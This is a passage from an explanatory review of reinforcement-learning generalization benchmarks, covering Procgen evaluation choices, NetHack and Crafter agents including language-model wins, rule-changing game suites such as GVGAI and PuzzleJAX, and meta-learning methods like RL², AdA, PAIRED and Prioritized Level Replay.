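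Other gains came from changing the network. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started from VSOP, an algorithm designed to explore better than PPO. They gave it the last 8 or 16 frames instead of one, processed them as a short video, and doubled the network's width in the larger version. The average normalized score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. They reasoned partly that one frame may not show which kind of level the agent is in, so recent history can help. The frames and video processing did not help PPO in the same way and lowered its score in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO explores too little to collect the varied data a larger network needs, but they did not test this directly.

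A team at the Technical University of Munich found the next improvement after a programming mistake shrank one layer of IMPALA to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well. That layer holds 84% of the standard network's parameters and takes as input a list of every feature at every position in the image. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with the average of each feature over the whole image. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA did, with 35% fewer parameters.

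Averaging discards most of the information about where objects are, so the policy is less sensitive to their exact positions. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the characters in BigFish by a few pixels, IMPALA's choice of actions changed a lot, while Impoola's stayed much the same. The benefit was greatest in games where the player moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja the view stays centered on the player, so an object's position on the screen is more informative, and IMPALA did better in those games early in training.

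In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, the same group (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) then redrew the games at up to 112 by 112 pixels, instead of the usual 64 by 64, without changing the rules or the field of view. Impoola's best score on new levels was 0.674, about 18% above a narrower version at the usual resolution, while IMPALA's best was 0.527. Sharper images helped most in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot and Maze, so low resolution had caused part of what looked like poor generalization.

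| System | Training levels | Steps per game | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI, 2020 | 200 | 8 million | 0.61 (mean, 20 games) |
| VSOP with 16 frames, 2024 | 200 easy | 25 million | 0.64 (mean), 0.70 (interquartile mean) |
| IMPALA with PPO at 80 × 80, 2026 | 200 easy | 25 million | 0.53 (interquartile mean) |
| Impoola with PPO at 112 × 112, 2026 | 200 easy | 25 million | 0.67 (interquartile mean) |

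The 2026 score is slightly lower than the 2024 score, but the two groups collected their test scores differently, and Trumpp and colleagues deliberately used plain PPO. Their best agents scored about 0.9 on the training levels and roughly a quarter less on new ones.

Many Procgen results do not belong in such a table. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that a penalty favoring simpler policies improved generalization, but it covers only four games, with 500 hard levels each. The Impoola experiments on the hard setting used 1,000 levels and 100 million steps, while the original Procgen paper used 500 levels and 200 million steps. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) mixes easy and hard levels and scores its agents on the same 200 levels they trained on, so its Procgen results do not measure generalization.

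### Comparing agents with random play

A policy network gives a probability for each action. A tester can *sample* from these probabilities, so that an action with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time, or be *greedy* and always take the most probable action. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) tested the same agents both ways on eight games and compared them with a player that presses buttons at random. The table shows average returns on held-out levels after 8 million steps of PPO training.

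| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Greedy actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but only half as much when they chose greedily. In FruitBot, they scored higher when they chose greedily, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

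A greedy agent can do worse than chance by getting stuck. If the action it rates highest runs into a wall, the screen doesn't change, so the agent chooses that action again. The DQN agent that gave the same wrong answer 20 times in the clothing game failed this way. One team in the 2020 competition saw this happen in Procgen, according to Mohanty and colleagues. The team also thought that sampling made its agent too erratic, so it compromised by making likely actions more likely without ruling out the rest. This raised its scores in every game.

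Procgen's duplicate buttons could also be the cause. Suppose a policy gives 15% probability to each of three buttons that move the player left, and 20% to a button that moves it down. The policy goes left 45% of the time, but greedy testing always picks the most probable button, which is down. Keshari checked this by adding the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing. The scores in Miner and Heist stayed below those of random play, and the score in CoinRun fell. This makes getting stuck the more likely explanation, though the check could not account for buttons that are equivalent only in some situations.

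On Heist, even the sampled policy was statistically indistinguishable from random play. It solved about 29% of new levels, while random play solved about 32%. Keshari also trained agents on Heist for 25 million steps. They learned to solve more than two thirds of their training levels, scoring 6.94 there compared with 3.54 for random play. On new levels they scored 3.00 and random play scored 3.15, so none of that skill measurably carried over.

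A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better play. After 8 million steps, the Heist agents had a gap of 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones, but the greedy agents did worse than random play on both sets of levels.

These agents were weak by Procgen standards. Their average normalized score on new levels was 0.19 after 8 million steps, and Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards. For most games, Keshari trained only six agents, three with each of two networks. Longer training might shrink the difference between sampled and greedy play, which was already small in StarPilot, where the policy was least random. The Heist result is harder to attribute to weak training because, by Keshari's reading of the published curve, the original Procgen agents also ended near 2 on new easy levels of that game.

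Beating random play is also a weak standard. A normalized score of 0 is the level of an agent that cannot see the screen, and random play in CoinRun scores −0.34. Dodgeball agents beat random play but scored −0.02, slightly worse than the agent that cannot see. Some papers, including *Impoola*, describe 0 as the level of random play, although the constants they use came from agents that could not see the screen.

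Keshari examined the released code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample actions when testing PPO-style agents. In nine, the test code inherits this behavior instead of setting it explicitly. Six report a running average collected during training, which mixes scores from several versions of the policy. Keshari does not conclude that any published score is wrong. Sampling was usually the better choice for agents whose policies still gave several actions substantial probability.

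The choice of test levels can also affect the result. Procgen picks them at random unless the tester fixes a seed. Keshari compared two networks on three draws of Heist levels, using the same agents each time, and the difference in test scores was statistically significant in some draws but not in others.

### What a closed gap shows

An agent that scores well on new levels, with little drop from its training levels, can handle the layouts, artwork and timing that one generator produces, and it can't be relying on memorized routes. In CoinRun, agents can do this after training on several thousand levels.

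Procgen doesn't test anything its level generators never vary. Maze makes mazes up to 25 cells wide, so a good score doesn't show how the agent would do in one 40 cells wide. CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent can score as well on new levels as on its training levels and still run past a coin that someone has moved.

The rules of each game stay the same across levels. Boulders always fall, and a key always opens the lock of its own color. An agent can learn these rules during training, so it never has to discover one during a test. The standard versions of the games also require little or no memory, so an agent that learns nothing from its mistakes within a level can still get a high score. Averaging over 16 games doesn't test whether an agent can learn new rules, because the average combines the scores of 16 agents that each play one game.

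Of the Procgen games, Plunder comes closest to changing the goal between levels. The agent fires at enemy ships, and a picture in the corner of the screen shows which color to attack in that level. The agent has to read the picture, but the rule for reading it is the same in every level. Without the picture, the agent would have to fire at a ship and see what happened.

Benchmarks can test such changes separately. Taboga and colleagues' suite of building-control tasks includes one test that changes only the goal, for example by adding a penalty for energy use in a building the agent already knows. Other tests change the building's physical behavior or the available controls, and the broadest moves the agent to a building with different sensors and controls. Procgen's held-out levels involve none of these changes.

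## Tests with long games or changing rules: NetHack, Crafter and game-description suites

Procgen's rules never change, and most of its games need little memory. NetHack and Crafter also have fixed rules, but they are harder because they have many rules and long games. GVGAI and PuzzleJAX use small, simple games, but they are harder than Procgen because the rules change from one game to the next.

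### NetHack: one life in a new dungeon

NetHack is a single-player game from 1987 that draws its dungeon in text characters. The player must descend about 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back to the surface and offer it to a god on another plane of existence. Players call this "ascending". Every game generates a new dungeon, so a player whose character dies must start again at the top of a different one.

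The NetHack Learning Environment, released in 2020, connects the game to reinforcement learning software. A 2021 competition invited both learning agents and hand-written programs. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) describe a game with hundreds of types of monsters and objects, in which a win can take hundreds of thousands of steps. People seldom work all this out for themselves. They consult long guides written by other players, and many read the game's source code.

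### The 2021 NetHack Challenge

The NetHack Challenge gave agents the full keyboard, with 113 actions, and changed the starting character from game to game. A Valkyrie is strong from the start, while a Tourist or a Healer is easy to kill. The organizers ranked entries by number of wins, then by median in-game score over 4,096 games. No agent won a game, so the median score decided the ranking.

Hand-written bots took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural track. The best single game by a hand-written bot scored five times as high as the best in the neural track. The top neural entry, RAPH, was a hybrid that used a trained network to fight monsters and ordinary code to explore, eat and manage its equipment.

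AutoAscend consists of "strategies" that can interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the program is exploring, combat takes over, and if the character is badly hurt, emergency healing takes over from combat. Its rules for food show how much its programmers knew about the game:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses until full.
2. If there are none and the character is hungry, eat stored rations.
3. If the character is fainting from hunger, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

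A learning agent would have to discover the third rule by starving, happening to pray, surviving, and connecting the prayer with the rescue. It would also have to learn not to pray again too soon. Hambro and colleagues say that one reason for the result is that it remains hard to learn which of many earlier actions caused a later outcome. Neural agents also struggled to find multi-step strategies such as "find Minetown", which a programmer can just write down, and it was unclear how to give an agent the contents of a NetHack guide.

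AutoAscend was still far from winning. The lowest possible score for a win is 12,200, and the average winning human game scores 6.98 million. Even when AutoAscend played a Valkyrie, it scored above 30,000 in only one game in 20. Ranking entries by their median score also encouraged caution. Some entries kept their characters on the upper levels, away from dangerous monsters, and many of those characters starved.

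Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, reported that the gap in median score was more than fourfold, possibly because they did not count the hybrid as neural. They recorded AutoAscend's games, including which strategy it was using at each moment, and trained networks on the recordings. Their best agent beat earlier fully neural ones by 127% when it learned only from recorded games, and by 25% when it also learned by playing. They found that scaling up alone would not close the gap to the best bots.

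### Choosing what to reward and measure

In NetHack, an agent can collect points indefinitely without leaving the first level of the dungeon, so the in-game score is a poor training reward. The reinforcement learning method in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) instead uses a "scout" reward for exploring the map. Each level's map is finite, so an agent must eventually go deeper to keep earning this reward. Access to the full keyboard also lets agents discover shortcuts, and one learned to make its character rest and heal for 99 steps by typing 9, 9 and then a third key. The paper still described NetHack as unsolved in April 2026.

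For language models, the usual test is BALROG, a collection of six game environments that includes both NetHack and Crafter. Its software translates the NetHack screen into text and the model's replies into key presses. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that BALROG's NetHack score is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached. The score is an estimate, from records of human games, of how often players who got that far went on to win. It ranges from 0% for a new character to 100% for a win and does not depend on the in-game score.

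A score of 20% does not mean that the agent had a 20% chance of winning, because people who reach a deep level have usually gathered good equipment on the way, whereas an agent might have just run down the stairs. Depth is also an imperfect measure of progress because, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out, players may need to backtrack or enter side branches such as the Gnomish Mines.

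### Language models and the first win

BALROG's standard agent sees only its last 16 observations and has no software tools. Fox and colleagues instead gave language models a coding environment and a log of every observation and action, which the models could search by writing programs. They also let each agent play five games in a row and keep the log throughout. The table compares the best results with two earlier ones.

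| Model | Setup | Best NetHack progression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox, a harness built for NetHack | 12.56% in 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG's standard agent | 20.61% in 5 games |
| GPT-5.6 | Searchable log, first game only | 25.66% in 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 | Searchable log kept over five games | 40.8% in 10 series |
| Kimi K3 | Searchable log kept over five games | 37.9% in 15 series |

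These are best results, so luck and the number of attempts affect them. The averages show more clearly how much the log helped. GPT-5.6's best of five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3's averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. The log helped only a little in the first game, when there was no earlier game to look up.

This experiment comes closer than most NetHack results to isolating memory, because the model and its other tools stayed the same. However, all five games in a series used the same random seed, so an agent could benefit from remembering the dungeon, which ordinary players cannot do, as well as from learning to play better.

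On September 21, 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a complete game of NetHack on a public server. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that it played a dwarven Valkyrie and won in 37,140 turns on its third attempt. Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files that served as its memory, and Kenny did not read the code. In January, Kenny had believed that a win would require a meticulously handcrafted harness.

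Astra had therefore won the game, though its best result in BALROG's five test games was 20.61%. The harness probably explains part of the gap, but other conditions differed too. A Valkyrie is one of the easiest characters, and Kenny describes the attempt as "open book, including the source", so Astra apparently had access to the game's code.

A model with a guide or the source code can skip most of the work of learning NetHack's rules, but it must still keep track of its character's supplies and dangers over tens of thousands of turns. Kenny observes that a model can explain a monster perfectly well and then fail to use that knowledge when the monster appears. A win with this help is good evidence of memory and long-term planning, but weak evidence that the model can discover rules.

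### Winning by search

Bots had won NetHack before the 2021 challenge, though not in the version it used. *LuckyMera* (2023) says that BotHack, the first bot to win, relied mostly on an exploit that the developers later removed. Another bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers.

In November 2026, the software-testing company Antithesis announced a much more reliable method for winning NetHack. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) report in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* that their system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. When it succeeds, the median time is under two minutes. They dismiss earlier wins, including Astra's, as narrow wins that depended on lucky seeds and easy characters.

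Their system works on a different problem. It runs the game in an environment where every event is exactly repeatable and searches for a winning sequence of moves. If one attempt ends in death, the system can try another, whereas Astra could not undo its moves. Permanent death is much of what makes NetHack hard for people, and a search that can repeat the game largely removes it. The company also drew on human knowledge and used AI agents to write instructions that guide the search.

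### Crafter and Craftax: long chains of prerequisites

Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft with a new landscape in each episode. It has 22 achievements, which range from collecting wood to finding a diamond, and many depend on others. For example, the player needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Making that pickaxe requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace, and mining the iron requires a stone pickaxe.

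Crafter's designer, Danijar Hafner, wanted a score that rewards a wide range of abilities. Let sᵢ be the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, and let N be 22. The score is

score = exp[(1/N) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

Suppose two agents each unlock an average of 11 of the 22 achievements per episode. The first unlocks the same 11 in every episode and never unlocks the others, so its score is √101 − 1, or about 9%. The second unlocks each of the 22 achievements in half of its episodes and scores 50%.

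BALROG scores Crafter differently. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, a model's score is the percentage of milestones it achieves, averaged over runs. Both of these imaginary agents would get 50%, so a language model's BALROG score is not comparable with a score from Hafner's formula.

In Hafner's 2021 tests on Crafter, human experts scored about 50% and the best learning agent about 10%. The agents mostly missed achievements at the end of long chains of steps, such as making iron tools and collecting a diamond. They also rarely ate a plant they had grown, which requires planting a sapling and protecting it until it ripens. Random exploration seldom produces either sequence.

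Craftax is a much faster version of Crafter that adds features inspired by NetHack, such as a dungeon with several levels. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes an agent that learned from scratch with PPO and a network with memory. The agent makes armor, casts fireballs and reaches the sixth dungeon level, earning 71% of the maximum return. It trained for 20 billion steps, 800 times as many as Procgen's easy setting allows.

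The rules stay the same throughout those 20 billion steps, so the agent can learn the recipes through practice. Craftax mainly tests whether the agent explores enough to find the recipes and can then carry out a long sequence of actions in a new landscape. Prior knowledge can replace much of the exploration. Anyone who has read about Minecraft knows to make a pickaxe before looking for iron, and a language model can give the same advice.

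General language models have now finished Minecraft, the game that Crafter imitates. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents in a newly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, which required a coherent plan across thousands of dependent steps. The agents divided the work, wrote 2,783 programs and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

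The agents also died 605 times. Each death would have ended a game of NetHack, but players in Minecraft come back to life, and the agents recovered items that their teammates had dropped. The agents played on the Easy setting and controlled their characters through an existing software library, so they did not need to work from pixels as most Crafter agents do.

### GVGAI: new arcade games, with and without a simulator

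Game-description languages let researchers change a game's rules as easily as Procgen changes level layouts. The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) project uses one designed for arcade games. A short text file defines the objects, what happens when they collide, and how the player wins. A researcher can make a harmless object deadly by editing one line.

GVGAI's competitions tested programs on games their developers had not seen. In the planning track, a program received a simulator of the game, also called a *forward model*, and had a fraction of a second to choose each move. Planning programs did far better than those in the learning track, which had no simulator and had to learn from actual play.

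A planner would have no trouble with the blue and red cells described earlier, because it can simulate stepping on each color before every move and never has to learn or remember which one is harmful.

The planning track therefore tests search under time pressure, and only the learning track tests whether an agent can discover rules. Familiar conventions can help a learner, since spikes are usually dangerous and keys usually open doors. They mislead it when a designer reverses them, whereas a program with a simulator can check whether they hold.

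### PuzzleJAX: thousands of puzzles designed by people

*PuzzleJAX* (Earle, Todd and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on PuzzleScript, a language that independent game designers have used since 2013. It converts existing PuzzleScript games into environments for AI agents and runs them much faster than the original software. It offers more than 2,500 games, all played on a grid of tiles.

PuzzleScript rules describe how a small pattern of tiles changes. The whole mechanic of Sokoban, in which the player pushes crates onto targets, fits in one line:

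`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

If the player is moving toward a crate in the next cell, the crate moves the same way. Reversing the arrows in this rule gives a game in which the player drags crates instead of pushing them. The two games could look identical on screen, but many solutions to the first would fail in the second.

Earle and colleagues tested search, reinforcement learning and language models on a few of these games. Simple search did best overall. Breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every sequence of two moves, and so on, completely solved half of the games within a limit of one million positions. It did poorly in games such as Zen Puzzle Garden, where the player rakes sand one cell at a time and the number of possible patterns grows very quickly. Monte Carlo tree search also did poorly when it evaluated positions by playing random moves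 from them, because a puzzle often has only a few exact solutions and random play almost never finds one.

The reinforcement learning agents used PPO and trained on the levels of each game separately. They were rewarded for reducing an automatic estimate of their distance from the winning condition. This worked fairly well in games with short solutions. In Atlas Shrank, the player has to carry boulders to build stairs up to a door. The reward led agents to walk along the ground floor and stop directly below the door, because any route to the solution first took them farther away.

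Using a network to guide the search, as in AlphaZero, looked promising, but Earle and colleagues say they need more trials before claiming that the network adds much to search alone. In the game Atlas Shrank, guided search did worse than ordinary search of the same depth.

The language models received each level as text, along with the rules and the meaning of every action. They solved some levels of Take Heart Lass, where running for the exit can be enough, but made little progress in most games. In one game, the player must spell "cat" or "act" by pushing some letters and pulling others. The models couldn't move the letters into place, although they could surely spell both words.

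This result is a poor guide to what language models can do now. Earle and colleagues say they had not yet tested newer models. They also gave the models no memory of earlier moves, no place to keep notes and no way to undo a mistake, and stopped them after 100 moves. The search programs, by contrast, could examine a million positions and return to any of them.

The three methods also faced different tasks. Search used an exact simulator, PPO trained on each game, and the language models had written rules but no practice. Only the language models had to play an unfamiliar game from its description, which tests whether a player can understand new rules and plan with them. A published solution would defeat the purpose of this test. General experience with puzzles helps only as far as the new rules resemble old ones. Earle and colleagues suggest hiding the rules from the models, as ARC-AGI-3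 does, but are not sure this would make the games harder.

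## Training across many tasks so that agents adapt

A PPO agent learns the rules of a PuzzleJAX game by changing its weights over many steps, which is too slow for a game it will play only a few times. Researchers can instead train an agent on so many different tasks that it learns to adapt quickly to a new one, even with its weights fixed. This is called *meta-learning*, or learning to learn.

### RL²: several attempts at each task

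Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, let an agent play several episodes of the same task in a row and keep its memory between them. The agent is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next. Besides the usual observation, it receives its last action, the reward that followed and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Training repeats four steps:

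1. Draw a task at random from a large family.
2. Let the agent play n episodes of it, keeping the hidden state throughout.
3. Adjust the weights to raise the total reward over all n episodes.
4. Clear the hidden state and draw another task.

The third step makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose every task has a green cell that is always worth 2 points and a blue cell that is worth 10 points in half of the tasks and −10 in the rest. The player picks one cell per episode. With a single episode, blue is worth 0 on average, so green is better. With five episodes, always picking green earns 10. If the player tries blue first and it is good, picking it every time earns 50. If it is bad, the player loses 10, then picks green four times and ends with −2. The average for trying blue first is 24, so training on the five-episode total favors exploring first and using the result afterwards.

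*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent learns both by changing its weights slowly, once per series of episodes, and by quickly adapting its hidden state within the series.

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with methods mathematicians had designed for two classic problems. In the first, the player chooses among slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. In the second, the player explores small, randomly generated environments with ten states and five actions.

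| Test | Random choice | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 machines, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 machines, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random environments, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random environments, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did best when time was short but fell behind when it was long. With 50 machines, RL²'s network matched the best method when trained to imitate that method's choices, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one the slow outer learning had found.

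In another test of RL², the agent navigated mazes that it saw in first person. It trained on 1,000 small mazes with two attempts at each. In new mazes of the same size, its average successful route fell from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second, so it was remembering where the target was. Further attempts brought no more improvement. In larger mazes, the second route was at least as short as the first only 71% of the time, compared with 92% in small ones.

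### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated 3D world with uneven terrain and simple objects. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) introduced the first version, in which each task combines a game, a world and any other players. It focused on zero-shot performance. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) then built XLand 2.0, whose tasks often require trial and error, and trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) to solve them within a few attempts.

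XLand 2.0 adds "production rules" that work like simple chemistry. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. To make a task, the generator picks a goal, such as holding a certain object, and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It scatters up to ten irrelevant objects around the world and adds dead-end rules, which can destroy something the player needs. Then it hides some information about the rules.

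AdA receives a coded description of the goal and any visible rules, so it is told what counts as success but often has to discover how to achieve it. These tasks therefore fall between games with stated rules and games with none. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but AdA keeps its memory. In training, it gets one to six attempts at each task.

Most tasks drawn at random from the pool of 25 billion would be too easy or too hard to teach AdA much. Bauer and colleagues tried two ways of picking better ones. The first compared AdA with a player that does nothing, and kept tasks where AdA's scores varied, differed from the idle player's and had room to improve. The second, Prioritized Level Replay, kept an archive of tasks where AdA's predictions of its own reward were furthest off. Both clearly beat random selection, and Prioritized Level Replay worked better,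 especially when AdA had many attempts. Under both methods the chosen tasks became more complex as AdA improved, although neither method selected for complexity.

AdA's memory is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, which can directly access stored information from earlier steps. It covers about the last 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest attempts. An ordinary recurrent network, like the one in RL², failed to adapt in XLand, but giving it access to its own stored states closed most of the gap with the transformer.

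Large networks learned poorly from scratch, and a transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. Bauer and colleagues overcame this with *distillation*, in which a new network learns to match the choices of one that has already trained. When a small teacher guided its first 4 billion steps, the large network overtook the small one. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the total amount of experience was equal. Bauer and colleagues suspect that networks develop bad internal features early in training that are hard to unlearn, which resembles the plasticity loss that Juliani and Ash measured.

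The main single-player version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of continuous play. This took five weeks on 64 TPU chips, including a week to train the teacher, and AdA was still improving at the end. Larger networks and longer memories raised its scores, most of all when it had several attempts. However, for a fixed amount of computing, a medium-sized network did best.

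### What AdA could and could not learn

The main test used 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with games and worlds not in the training set. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of the tasks. It had trained with at most six attempts per task, but it kept improving until the 13th. Another version, trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory, kept improving through more than half an hour of play.

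In one hand-made task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. AdA tried different pairs of objects until it found the right pair, then repeated the solution more quickly. With eight attempts, it scored nearly as well as a version given extra training on the test tasks.

AdA planned its exploration less carefully than the example of the green and blue cells suggests. It had access to the number of attempts, but its first-attempt score was the same whether it had one or eight. If it had given up early points to gather information, the score with eight attempts should have been lower. Bauer and colleagues say that this sacrifice may not help in XLand, or that their training may have discouraged it by discounting later rewards.

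For a comparison with people, 100 players tried 30 hand-made tasks after practicing on 23 others. Both the players and AdA got better with more attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast on most tasks. The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the result is better evidence about speed of improvement than about skill. "Human-timescale" describes only how quickly AdA adapts to a new task. AdA had already trained in XLand for 100 billion steps, whereas the players had only the 23 practice tasks to get used to it.

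People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. In one called Spacer Tool, the player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Tasks in which one object serves as a tool to move another were extremely rare in training, and AdA never solved this one, even after a person demonstrated the solution. A version with extra training on the test tasks also failed. The same happened in a task where the player must turn a fragile object into something safe to carry, move it, and turn it back.

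Demonstrations did help with some simpler problems. Without one, AdA tended to walk to a black cube when the goal was a yellow one in the other direction, probably because of a habit from training. After one demonstration, it went to the yellow cube. Memory can therefore help correct a habit or fill in a missing fact, but in these tests it did not enable AdA to use a kind of solution that was absent from its training.

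### Choosing levels by regret

A good training level is one where the agent does worse than it could. The usual measure is *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the agent's actual return:

regret(π, level) = best achievable return − return of π

Regret is about zero on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, where no agent could do better. It is hard to calculate because the best achievable return is usually unknown.

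Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate regret with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together. A builder places the walls, the exit and the starting point of a maze. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then each play the maze several times. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The builder and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

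Suppose the builder can choose between a maze with a long, winding route and one whose exit is walled off.

| | Level A: winding route | Level B: exit walled off |
|---|---|---|
| Antagonist's best return | 8 | 0 |
| Protagonist's average return | 2 | 0 |
| Estimated regret | 6 | 0 |

PAIRED chooses A, whereas a builder rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would choose B, where there is nothing to learn. Once the protagonist also averages 8 on A, the regret is zero and the builder has to find a harder maze. When faster solutions earn more, the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the difficulty tends to rise gradually. But the regret estimate depends on the antagonist, so it can't distinguish a difficult maze that neither player can solve yet from an impossible one.

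Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. The protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and another difficult maze in 18%. Agents trained by a builder that only tried to make them fail solved the same mazes in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, do without both the builder and the second player. Their method, PLR, needs only a generator that can rebuild a level from its seed. It uses the agent's value function, which predicts the return from each situation. After an episode of T steps, PLR compares each prediction Vₜ with a better estimate V̂ₜ that takes into account what happened next:

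score = (1/T) · Σ |V̂ₜ − Vₜ|

In the same two mazes, an agent that sometimes reaches the exit of A will often predict its return badly, say by 1.5 points on average. On B it always fails and has learned to expect this, so its error is only 0.1. PLR then chooses the next level with probability

P = (1 − ρ) · P_score + ρ · P_stale

P_score weights each level by (1/rank)^(1/β), where β sets how strongly PLR favors the top-ranked levels. With β = 0.5, A's weight is 1 and B's is (1/2)² = 0.25, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. P_stale favors levels the agent has not played for a while, because their scores may be out of date. If the agent last played A two episodes ago and B eight episodes ago, P_stale is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With ρ = 0.1, the final probability is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B.

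Prediction error is a rougher guide than PAIRED's comparison of two players. If a level's reward depended on a coin toss, the agent's predictions would stay wrong however well it played, and PLR would keep returning it to that level. But the method adds little computation and is easy to add to existing algorithms. It improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games, and combined with the image-altering method UCB-DrAC, it raised the average test return to more than 76% above standard PPO's.

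### Training inside a learned world model

PAIRED and PLR need a working simulator. Güzel and colleagues replaced the simulator with a world model trained on recordings. For each of seven Procgen games, they recorded a million steps of play by expert, mediocre and random players on 200 levels. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, to predict the next screen from the last four screens and actions. Other networks predicted the reward and whether the episode would end.

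The agent never plays the real game during training. It starts from a recorded screen and plays on inside the world model for 5 to 22 steps. A version of PLR chooses which starting screens to reuse and how long each imagined episode should last. It counts only errors where the result was better than expected, on the theory that the agent can learn more from them. In CoinRun, it began choosing longer episodes more often late in training.

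The table shows average returns on levels that were not in the recordings. The second column gives the best result among six methods that learned directly from the same recordings.

| Game | Best method without a world model | World model, random choice of starts | World model with PLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
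| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of starting screens. With random starts, the world model was only slightly better than the other methods, and slightly worse in Miner. The absolute scores are also low. In Heist, even the best is no higher than Keshari's figure for random play, although the two sets of levels may differ. The experiment shows that a curriculum can work inside an imagined game, but the imagined games had the same rules as the recorded ones.

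### Learning to improve from recordings of learning

An agent can also learn to adapt by imitating another agent's progress. In *algorithm distillation*, researchers save the games an agent plays as it improves over a whole training run. They train a transformer to predict the agent's next action from a long stretch of this history. In a new task, the transformer tends to improve in the same way as its own history grows, even though its weights stay fixed.

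This improvement is unreliable because one unlucky episode, which the transformer treats as evidence about how to play, can make the next few worse. To address this, *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also trains the transformer to predict its expected return and adds each prediction to the history. The transformer can then evaluate an action against its predicted return instead of relying only on the rewards from a few noisy episodes.

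In a door-unlocking task in Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds, the share of episodes whose return was at least 5% lower than the previous episode's fell from 4.9% with ordinary algorithm distillation to 0.2% with the modified version. The average return rose from 0.940 to 0.966. Hiding the predictions from the transformer, while still training it to make them, removed part of the benefit.

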